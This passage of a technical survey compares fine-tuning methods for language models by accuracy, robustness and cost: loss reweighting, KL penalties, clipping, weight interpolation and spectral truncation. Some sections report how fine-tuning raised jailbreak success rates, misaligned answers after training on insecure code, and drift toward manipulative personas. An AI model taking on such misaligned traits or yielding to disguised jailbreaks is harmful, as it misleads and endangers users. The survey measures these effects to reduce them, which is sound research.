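| Medicine, Llama 3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The $-p$ loss clearly outperformed $-\log p$ where the model was already strong, but the model learned nothing from it on the puzzles. In a separate test on general instructions, $-\log p$ worked better at 3 billion parameters and $-p$ worked better at 14 billion. The training data stayed the same, so differences between datasets cannot explain the change.

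The exact shape of the loss seems to matter less than leaving out unlikely tokens. When Li and colleagues kept the standard loss but skipped tokens with probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16, higher than with $-p$. On the 1.5B version, the least likely 10% of tokens accounted for most of the standard loss's disadvantage.

They also studied a family of losses that connects the two:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{with a gradient of size } p^\alpha(1-p)$$

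As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the standard loss, and $\alpha = 1$ gives $-p$ plus a constant. The gradient is largest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so at $\alpha = 10$ training concentrates on tokens with a probability of about 0.91. In mathematics, accuracy rose as $\alpha$ increased to about 1, then stayed level. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the smallest tested.

Average probability takes little compute to measure before training, but it reflects the model's confidence rather than its knowledge. A model that is confidently wrong about a subject needs large corrections, and the $-p$ loss suppresses them.

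### Using a teacher for uncertain tokens

Multiplying the loss by $p$ weakens the lesson without offering a better one. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* makes this precise by writing many losses as a match to a target distribution,

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\pi},$$

where $\delta_y$ puts all its probability on the example's token and $\gamma$ is the trust in that token. Standard fine-tuning has $\gamma = 1$. DFT has $\gamma = p$ and fills the rest with the model's own current probabilities, which produce no gradient. Methods that penalise distance from the original model fill it with the original model's probabilities instead.

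The paper's method, Target-SFT, also sets $\gamma = p$ but uses a second model as a teacher. It fills the remaining $1-\gamma$ of the target with a blend proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T^{\eta}$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $\eta$ sets its influence. Suppose the example's token has a probability of 0.1 under $\pi_\theta$ and $\eta = 1$. DFT sets the target for this token at $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, whether the token is right or wrong. Target-SFT sets it at 0.91 if the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.9, but at only 0.145 if the teacher gives it 0.05.

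In the table, "distillation" means training on a fixed mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the example answers. The first two rows use different sets of mathematics solutions.

| Training data and model | Standard | Loss weighted by $p$ | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.88 | 37.33 | 25.76 | 39.49 |
| OpenR1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
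| Medicine, Llama 3.1-8B | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.36 | 47.42 | 50.18 | 52.72 |

Target-SFT had the highest average score in all ten combinations of data and model tested. However, it had more information than standard fine-tuning, because the teacher was usually a professionally instruction-tuned version of the same model. The main comparison omits the teacher's own scores, so it does not show whether using the teacher directly would work better. Results also depended on $\eta$. In one setting they ranged from 34.30 to 38.05, though even the lowest beat the $p$-weighted loss, which scored 32.94.

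The same mathematics model did much better with the $p$-weighted loss on one dataset and much worse on the other, so the choice of loss depends on the example answers as well as on model strength. Some of the variation may be noise. On OpenR1, the 7B model scored lower than the 1.5B model with the $p$-weighted loss (32.20 against 39.00). Llama 3.1-8B's medical score with this loss was 7 points below the one Li and colleagues obtained with the same type of loss.

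### Which direction to choose

The right direction depends on the share $e$ of *high-loss* examples that are wrong. Suppose that extra weight on a valid example brings a benefit $g$, and extra weight on a wrong one does harm $h$. More weight on high-loss examples then helps if $(1-e)\,g > e\,h$, or

$$e < \frac{g}{g+h}.$$

If benefit and harm are equal, the limit is one half. The share $e$ can be far higher than the error rate of the whole dataset, and it changes during training. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples has 50 that are wrong and 100 that are valid but hard. Early on, 45 of the wrong examples and 90 of the hard ones might have high losses, so a third of the high-loss examples are wrong. Once the model has learned all but 15 of the hard examples, the share is three quarters if the same 45 wrong examples still have high losses. Emphasising high losses could therefore help at first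 and do harm later. Eventually the model may memorise the wrong answers too, and then their losses no longer distinguish them from valid examples.

DRO makes more sense when people have checked the answers, the model can still learn the hard cases, and those cases matter in use. Discounting high losses makes more sense when a strong model trains on unchecked data. If the model is weak and the data is full of errors, neither method is safe, because a low probability is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Better labels or a reliable teacher would then help more than another weighting rule.

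A developer can estimate $e$ by checking a random sample of high-loss examples by hand. If 20 out of 50 are wrong, the estimate is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The two directions can also work at different levels, with a bounded loss on tokens and a worst case over examples or groups. If the loss for each answer is the average of $1-p$ over its tokens, it lies between 0 and 1. KL weights at $\tau = 1$ can then differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so no single wrong answer can dominate a large batch. The negative log-likelihood is unbounded, so the weights have no such limit.

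## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model

A large pretrained model handles many dialects, formats and topics because its training text contained them. Fine-tuning can destroy some of this breadth. A developer can try to preserve the model's existing robustness by restricting how much fine-tuning changes the model, which doesn't require optimising for a worst case or collecting group labels or rewordings. The restriction can apply to the model's output probabilities, to its weights, or to particular directions in which the weights move.

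### A penalty on changed outputs

The most direct restriction adds a KL penalty to the standard loss. If $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, the loss at each position of an example answer becomes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best prediction at that position is a mixture, with weight $1/(1+\beta)$ on the example's token and $\beta/(1+\beta)$ on the original model's probabilities. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the original model gave the token a probability of 0.1. Standard fine-tuning pushes this probability towards 1, while the penalised loss is lowest at 0.70. The frozen copy needs its own forward pass for every batch.

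KL divergence seems to be a better measure of harmful change than distance between weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs. Three measures of weight change each explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

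However, a good measure of damage may not be a good penalty. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, and it lowered scores both on the training task and elsewhere. They report no other coefficient, so a different one might have worked better.

### Clipping each update

Their own method, proximal SFT (PSFT), borrows a device from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It compares the current model with a recent copy of itself, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, through the ratio $r_t = \pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$, and maximises the average of

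$$\min\big(r_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big) = \min(r_t,\; 1+\epsilon).$$

The gradient for each token is $r_t$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_t)$ while the ratio $r_t$ is below $1+\epsilon$, and zero above it. Immediately after the copy is refreshed, every ratio equals 1 and the update matches that of standard fine-tuning. Tokens whose probability has since risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ stop contributing to the gradient until the next refresh.

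With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to about 0.013 before clipping stops it, so the token needs about 19 refreshes to reach 0.9. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the clipping limit. PSFT therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from the original.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematical solutions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on seven tests of other abilities.

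| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.98 | 59.85 | 20.11 | 52.70 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 47.99 | 57.90 | 36.80 | 50.49 |
| With KL penalty | 47.08 | 57.38 | 34.51 | 49.31 |
| PSFT | 46.98 | 61.26 | 35.93 | 59.25 |
| Standard, then PSFT | 48.17 | 58.53 | 38.36 | 53.48 |

PSFT lost about a point in mathematics and gained 3.4 and 8.8 points on other tasks. Most of that gain came from one instruction-following test, IFEval, where Llama scored 69.75 with PSFT and 33.45 with standard fine-tuning. Running standard fine-tuning first removed this advantage, and the PSFT phase that followed did not restore it.

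Refreshing the reference copy is essential. When Zhu and colleagues kept the original model as a fixed reference, Qwen's score on a set of competition problems rose only from 11.25 to 13.02, compared with 19.38 when the reference was refreshed regularly and 22.08 under standard fine-tuning. Instruction following was highest with the fixed reference, at 76.46, because the hard limit on distance from the original model protected old abilities by preventing most of the learning.

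The ratio is also a crude measure of how far the model moves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO's clipping estimates the change in the whole distribution from a single token. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 exceeds the limit, while a much larger change in percentage points, from 0.50 to 0.63, stays within it. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a variant of clipping that reduces the gradient on unlikely tokens instead of removing it.

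### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight interpolation leaves training alone and corrects the model afterwards. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method, WiSE-FT, for image models. It takes the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with $\theta_0$ works because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. In the original experiments, interpolation improved accuracy under distribution shift and kept it high on the fine-tuning distribution.

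The curvature argument for forgetting may explain why such a good compromise can exist. Suppose each loss is roughly quadratic along the line between the two models, with the loss on old tasks lowest at the original model and the loss on the new task lowest at the fine-tuned one. Then the damage to old abilities grows as $\alpha^2$, while the remaining excess loss on the new task shrinks as $(1-\alpha)^2$. Halfway along, the model has three quarters of the improvement on the new task and a quarter of the damage to old abilities.

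Tests on language models are less consistent. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late checkpoints of SFT. The averaged models were more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and reinforcement learning from them reached higher accuracy with less data. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small model, the average score on six tests was 0.4141 before SFT, 0.4137 after it and 0.4150 at $\alpha = 0.875$. But at $\alpha = 0.75$ it was 0.4133, lower than both before and after SFT, so differences of this size are probably noise.

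Interpolation can also happen during training. *Forget About It* (2025) periodically averages a model's current weights with an earlier checkpoint as the model learns several tasks in turn. This worked about as well as replay, which mixes old data into the new, although replay did better in some cases. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging worked better than replay for models trained on human preferences.

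Adding a penalty during training may have much the same effect as interpolating afterwards. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a study of video search, a penalty that kept outputs near the original model's reached the same trade-off as training without the penalty and then interpolating with the original model. The penalty avoided a separate search for $\alpha$, but interpolation lets a developer try many compromises after a single training run.

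### Cutting weak directions out of the update

Interpolation shrinks every part of the weight change equally. Spectral truncation keeps some parts in full and deletes the rest. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the singular value decomposition of the change in each weight matrix,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

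Each term detects a pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds a pattern $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the $k$ strongest terms and adds them to the original weights, without further training.

The experiments covered three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four classification tasks with known shortcuts. In CivilComments, for example, toxic comments often mention certain identity groups. In all 12 combinations of model and task, truncation reduced the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it, with at most 2 points of accuracy lost.

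The size of the best result is unclear. The abstract gives up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but the largest reduction within the 2-point limit in the detailed results is 68%, or about threefold. The smallest is 23%. These figures are also optimistic, because Sun and Troitskii report the value of $k$ that shrank the gap most. Choosing $k$ this way requires group labels, although the truncation itself does not.

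Keeping random terms or the weakest ones worked less well, so it matters which terms are kept. But the best settings kept only 5–20% of the terms, so the deleted "tail" was most of the update. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from partly returning to the original model. Their controls do not include a comparison with interpolation, which would help separate this effect from the rest of the benefit.

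### Blocking a shortcut's direction

GRASP, by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, looks for the shortcut at the opposite end of the ordering:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each trained matrix, find the strongest singular directions $u$ and $v$ of the update, then discard the fine-tuned model.
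3. Fine-tune again from the original model, removing the component along these directions from every gradient $G$: $\;G \leftarrow G - (u^\top G v)\, u v^\top$.

If $u$ and $v$ both point along the first coordinate, the last step sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The original model's weights along this direction do not change, so GRASP blocks new reliance on the shortcut without removing what the model had already learned.

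The theory assumes that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, that the real task is spread over many directions, and that the shortcut's push is much stronger than the task's. With enough data, the overlap between the detected and true directions is then at least about $1 - 2m/(s\sqrt{r})$, where $m$ and $s$ are the average strengths of the task and the shortcut and $r$ is the number of task directions. If the shortcut is four times as strong as the task and the task has 16 directions, the overlap is at least about 0.875.

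The experiments used data that teaches a narrow task along with an unwanted general attitude. In the first two rows below, the side effect is the share of harmful or hostile ("misaligned") answers to unrelated questions. In the last row, it is the share of right-leaning answers to political questions.

| Training data and model | Side effect, LoRA | Side effect, GRASP | Task score, LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
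|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32B | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5B | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5B | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The first figure depends heavily on incoherent answers. Excluding them lowers the rate after ordinary LoRA training from 59.1% to 4.0%, though GRASP still reduces it to zero. In the financial test, the untrained model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for content. Fine-tuning therefore made its advice worse, and some of GRASP's apparent gain may come from learning less of the data. GRASP also requires two training runs.

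### Do shortcuts have a fixed place?

Truncation keeps the strongest direction and GRASP blocks it, so the two methods rest on opposite assumptions about which directions contain shortcuts. Both assumptions can hold for their own data. In the GRASP experiments, all or most examples expressed the same attitude, and the original model gave it low probability. In CivilComments, the link between identity and toxicity is looser and competes with a strong, legitimate signal. A shortcut's rank would then depend on its strength relative to the task. The type of training also matters, since Sun and Troitskii used full fine-tuning and found that LoRA did not allow the same separation of shortcut and task.

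One of their controls fits neither account well. They added a marker to every negative film review, so that the marker predicted the label perfectly. The fine-tuned model relied on it and scored 51% on a test where the marker was unrelated to the label. Such a consistent signal should dominate the strongest directions, yet keeping only the top 5% of them almost eliminated the shortcut and raised accuracy to 87%. The original model scored 88%, so in this case truncation simply undid the fine-tuning.

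Jin and colleagues studied the singular directions of the full weight matrices rather than those of the update. In their card-game experiments, restoring either the original directions for the largest 20% of singular values or the first quarter of the layers recovered 70–80% of out-of-distribution performance. Since either repair works, the damage does not have one clear location. Nobody has yet shown by direct measurement that a shortcut occupies a particular set of directions, so a direction's rank by singular value is a weak reason to delete it without testing the result.

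### Why reinforcement learning moves the model less

Reinforcement learning often changes a model little, even without an explicit restriction. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-word probabilities before and after training on mathematics. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one reinforcement learning method and more than 98% with another. SFT changed them at far more positions, spread throughout the answers.

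Reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than SFT because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% and correct answer C 10%. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and strengthens the correct ones, which moves the model towards giving B 75% of the time and C 25%. The KL divergence of this result from the original is 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the SFT data contains only answer C, the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the correct solution closest to the original model. In their digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

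*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Target task | Llama 3.1-8B, SFT | Llama 3.1-8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
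| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, but Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except when Llama learned instruction following. They also found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so it is probably not a general law. Both teams agree that training on the model's own current answers is what matters.

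SFT can also train on correct answers that the model generates itself. Training on answers generated before fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each epoch caused little or none. It also matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task. This method requires a way to check answers, and the model must sometimes get them right.

Reinforcement learning after SFT can also repair some of the damage. In the card game with changed rules, it raised Llama's accuracy from 8.97% to 15.38%, recovering three quarters of what prolonged SFT had lost, and recovered almost all of Qwen's smaller loss. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could no longer restore the earlier performance when SFT had gone on too long.

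### When the original model is weak or biased

Staying close to the original model helps only if that model does well under the new conditions. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), interpolation at $\alpha = 0.5$ improved every baseline method on a collection of drawings and photographs, where the original image model was strong. On wildlife photographs, where that model was poor, the same methods did better without interpolation. The speech recognition study *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7, and errors rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the original.

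Language models show the same limit. Li and colleagues place clipped and KL-penalised training in the same family as the $-p$ loss, because all of them favour outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. The standard loss beat $-p$ on the letter puzzles and when they trained models to follow instructions in languages with little training data, which are often the groups that a robust method is supposed to help.

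A bias from pretraining is harder to notice, since the model may score well on average. Interpolation and KL penalties pull the model back towards the bias, and GRASP preserves it by design when it lies along a blocked direction. Truncation worked on the film-review model because the original model had never seen the marker. Before choosing any of these methods, a developer should therefore score the original model on a sample of the shifted data, separately for each group that matters.

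## How the methods compare with standard fine-tuning on accuracy, robustness and cost

Most results so far come from studies of a single method, each with its own models, data and amount of tuning, so the gains they report cannot be ranked against each other. A few studies have trained the same models with several objectives, but the one that covers the largest number of robust methods did not test a model that generates text.

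### Robust methods on a preference task

Hanselle and colleagues trained a small network to predict which of two answers people prefer. A frozen language model turned each conversation into 1,024 numbers, and the network converted these into a score. They trained the network on about 30,000 pairs in which annotators had picked the more helpful answer, and tested it on about 42,000 pairs in which annotators had picked the more harmless one. The error is the fraction of pairs in which the network gives the rejected answer the higher score, so guessing gives an error of about 0.5.

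The researchers tried each method at up to 32 settings. They chose among the settings using either ordinary validation data about helpfulness or half of the harmlessness pairs, and measured the error on the other half of those pairs.

| Method | Error, chosen on helpfulness data | Error, chosen on harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| KL reweighting | 0.492 | 0.492 |
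| Label smoothing | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Mixup | 0.461 | 0.400 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.401 | 0.396 |
| Random input noise | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Validation data also picks the method | 0.480 | 0.386 |
| Validation data picks a combination | 0.474 | 0.321 |

With standard training on helpfulness, the network learned almost nothing about harmlessness. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the error by about 10 points. Wasserstein DRO, which searches for the worst perturbation of the inputs, reduced it by about 9, so it was no better than random noise. With about 21,000 test pairs, sampling error is only about 0.3 points, but each figure seems to come from a single training run.

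The KL result is only weak evidence about strong reweighting. Hanselle and colleagues limited every method to strengths that raised the loss on ordinary validation data by at most 5%. Within that limit, the KL weights had an effective sample size of at least 95% of the batch. In a batch of 128, that is about as even as weighting 122 examples equally and ignoring the rest, which corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 0.05. Such mild reweighting made no difference in their experiments, and stronger reweighting would have raised the loss on ordinary data further.

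These results are also indirect evidence about SFT. The network scores finished answers and never generates text, so an early mistake cannot lead to later ones. It also uses representations from a frozen language model, whereas SFT changes the representations. The frozen model's developers had trained it on the same collection of preferences, so its representations may already have separated harmful answers from harmless ones. In that case, only the small network faced a real shift.

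The same researchers compared group methods on the bird photographs, using one training recipe and three runs per method. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with standard training, 80.6% with fixed equal group weights, 79.7% with group DRO weights computed afresh for each batch, and up to 81.4% with weights carried over between batches. The standard deviations were 1 to 3 points, so the group methods are hard to tell apart. There is still a clear reason to carry the weights over, because the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images and is often missing from a batch. It is missing from about a fifth of batches of 128 and would be missing from about 83% of batches of 16. When it is missing, weights computed afresh favour the wrong group.

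### Choosing settings for an unseen shift

Random noise reached an error of 0.388 on the preference task only because the researchers had chosen noise in advance and used validation data just to set its strength. When they also used ordinary validation data to choose the method, the error was 0.480, only 0.01 lower than with standard training. No robust method had lowered the loss on that data by more than 0.0001, so it gave almost no indication of which method would help with harmlessness. The same problem explains the gap between 0.474 and 0.321 for combinations of methods.

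The figure of 0.321 required about 21,000 labelled harmlessness pairs for validation. A developer who had those pairs could train on them instead, but the researchers did not test this. A smaller sample can still be enough to choose between a few candidates. With 500 pairs, each error estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point gain. But 500 pairs are too few to search the roughly 1,500 configurations in this experiment. If all the configurations were equally good and their estimates were independent, the one with the lowest estimated error would appear about 7 points better than it was.

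Validation data from a related shift can sometimes replace data from the real one. Hanselle and colleagues also trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Standard training had an error of 25.1%. The chosen combination had an error of 24.0% when selected on clean images, 14.8% when selected on the other three groups, and 12.2% when selected on the tested group itself. Using the other corruptions for validation therefore closed 78% of the gap between selecting on clean images and selecting on the tested group.

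However, *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) found no reliable gain from a similar idea. Its rule favoured settings that performed well and evenly across training domains, each held out in turn. Across 14 new domains, the rule raised accuracy by 0.097 percentage points over ordinary validation (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960), and it did worse on nine of them. One possible explanation is that image corruptions resemble each other more than arbitrary domains do. Holding out some prompt templates may therefore help a model handle new templates but do little to prepare it for new dialects.

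If the developer knows how the mix of requests will change, there is a more direct correction. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. It multiplies the loss on each validation example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{validation}}(x)},$$

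the ratio of how common that kind of input will be in use to how common it is in the validation data. Take the two models from the opening example, with losses of 0.3 and 1.5 for model 1 and 0.5 and 0.7 for model 2. Group B makes up 10% of the validation data, and the developer expects it to make up half of future requests. Each group B example then gets a weight of 5 and each group A example a weight of 0.56. The weighted averages are 0.90 and 0.60, so the developer selects model 2, although the ordinary averages of 0.42 and 0.52 favour model 1. The correction cannot account for requests that are absent from the validation data.

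Unequal tuning can also make a method appear better than standard training when it is not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, cited in the same paper, applied a consistent selection procedure to many methods for new domains and found that carefully tuned standard training matched most of them. In a pilot study by Hanselle and colleagues with 25% wrong labels, Mixup's advantage over standard training was 1.8 points after 60 passes over the data and 7.2 points after 180, but only 1.9 points when validation data determined how long each method trained. Most of the 7.2-point advantage came from training the standard model for too long.

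Choosing a better checkpoint does not always make standard training robust, though. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers data from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. Standard training never came close to its in-distribution performance, even with the best checkpoint chosen using the test data.

### Six objectives and their effects on safety

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six ways of fine-tuning on harmless tasks. None of them minimises a worst case, but the study tests two kinds of side effect under nearly equal conditions. Besides SFT, DPO and SFT with a KL penalty, it included three less familiar objectives:

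- ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that favours a preferred answer over a rejected one.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker before each prompt to label the example as safe or unsafe.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with the request.

All runs used the same LoRA settings and learning rate, with 25,000 to 800,000 training tokens. The researchers then sent the models harmful requests disguised in five ways, such as asking the model to play a character without rules. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over training lengths. The 95% intervals are ±1.0 to ±1.9 percentage points.

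| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Outside mathematics, the objectives differed by at most 1.6 points, which is within the noise. In mathematics, ORPO was the safest and the KL penalty the least safe. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SFT and DPO became vulnerable fastest with longer training, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited the increase, and they report similar rates for all objectives after short training. These statements are hard to reconcile with the KL penalty's average, which is 3 points above SFT's.

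Greater safety also came with lower accuracy. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting had a slightly higher attack success rate, 9.3%, but solved 73.5%.

The other side effect was persona drift, a change in the character that the model's answers express. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, answers typical of narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy became more common with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but their frequency did not change significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty.

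ORPO had an advantage in both tests because its rejected answers included unsafe ones, which SFT did not use. The result for the KL penalty is puzzling because the penalty was so weak that, with a coefficient of 0.001, a divergence of 1 adds only 0.001 to the loss. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty, which would reward divergence, so it presumably contains a sign error.

### Shortcuts in 10% and 90% of the data

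Shuieh and colleagues compared SFT with DPO and KTO, a method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. They built nine training sets with a shortcut in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each. They tested the resulting 162 models on data without the restriction or cue. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples affected.

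| Task and shortcut | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, every right answer is from 1 to 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Mathematics, right answers contain certain words | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Questions on a text, right answers contain a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Questions on a text, the answer comes late in the text | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
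| Questions on a text, the right answer is "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |
| Instructions, only three words to include | 38.5 / 32.9 | 40.1 / 37.1 | 38.4 / 39.9 |

Adding an extra word or date did little harm to any method. SFT's score fell most when the training answers varied little. It lost 36 points when 90% of them were "no answer", while DPO lost 2.5. But on questions about a text, SFT started with a higher score and kept its lead in the other two cases. In mathematics, it was well behind at both levels. On two other instruction tasks, SFT scored zero at both levels, so the shortcut's effect on it can't be measured there.

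DPO's stability may reflect less training. SFT made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003, so the product of passes and learning rate was 20 times as large for SFT. Another possible explanation is that DPO also trained on wrong answers, which SFT did not use. The paper does not report scores for the untrained models, which would help to separate these explanations. A fairer test would compare models that had learned the task equally well, as Watts and colleagues did when measuring forgetting.

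### What each method costs

Counting passes through the network gives an estimate of the extra time. Suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit of time. When all the weights are trainable, the backward pass takes about 2 units, one to carry the error signal back through the layers and one to compute the gradients of the weights. A standard training step therefore takes 3 units. A penalty that compares the model with a frozen copy adds one forward pass, which raises the total to 4 units, or 1.33 times the standard.

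An adversarial search over inputs needs a forward pass and an error signal at each inner step, but no gradients for the weights. With $K$ inner steps before the update, the relative cost is

$$\frac{3 + 2K}{3},$$

which is 3 for $K = 3$. If the software computes the weight gradients anyway, the cost rises to $K + 1 = 4$. Hanselle and colleagues measured 25 seconds per pass over the data for an image model with three inner steps, and 7 seconds for standard training. The ratio of 3.6 lies between the two estimates.

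In the next table, a time of 1.0 equals one standard training step. Figures marked "measured" come from experiments, and the rest follow from the algorithms. The last column lists the validation data a developer needs to tune each method for its intended purpose.

| Method | Relative time | Extra memory | Extra training data | Added settings | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, CVaR or chi-squared weights | 1.0, or 1.33 if a first pass collects the losses | Negligible | None | Radius, temperature or tail fraction | Group labels or shifted data |
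| Group DRO | 1.0; at most 1.05 measured | One weight per group | Group labels | Step size, stronger regularisation | Group labels |
| Domain weights from small models | 1.0, plus two small runs; 1.08 measured in pretraining | None in the final run | Source of each example | Type of reference loss | Each domain |
| Random noise in embeddings | 1.0 | Negligible | None | Noise size | Shifted data |
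| Adversarial inputs, three inner steps | 3.0–4.0; 3.6 measured | One perturbation per example | None | Radius, step size, number of steps | New wordings |
| Shuffled wordings | 1.0, but often more steps | None | Several templates | Number of templates | New wordings |
| Consistency penalty | 2.0 per pair of wordings | A second wording in each batch | Paraphrases | Penalty weight | New wordings |
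| SAM | 2.0; 1.95 measured, or 2.15 with LoRA | A copy of the trained weights | None | Radius | Later training or rounding |
| Bi-LoRA | About 1.0; 1.09 measured | 3% measured | None | Radius, size of second module | Later training or rounding |
| Discounting unlikely tokens | 1.0 | None | None | Shape of the loss | Checked answers |
| KL penalty | 1.33, or about 1.5 with LoRA | A frozen copy, except with LoRA | None | Strength | Old abilities |
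| Weight interpolation | 1.0 | Original weights on disk | None | Mixing proportion | Old abilities and shifted data |

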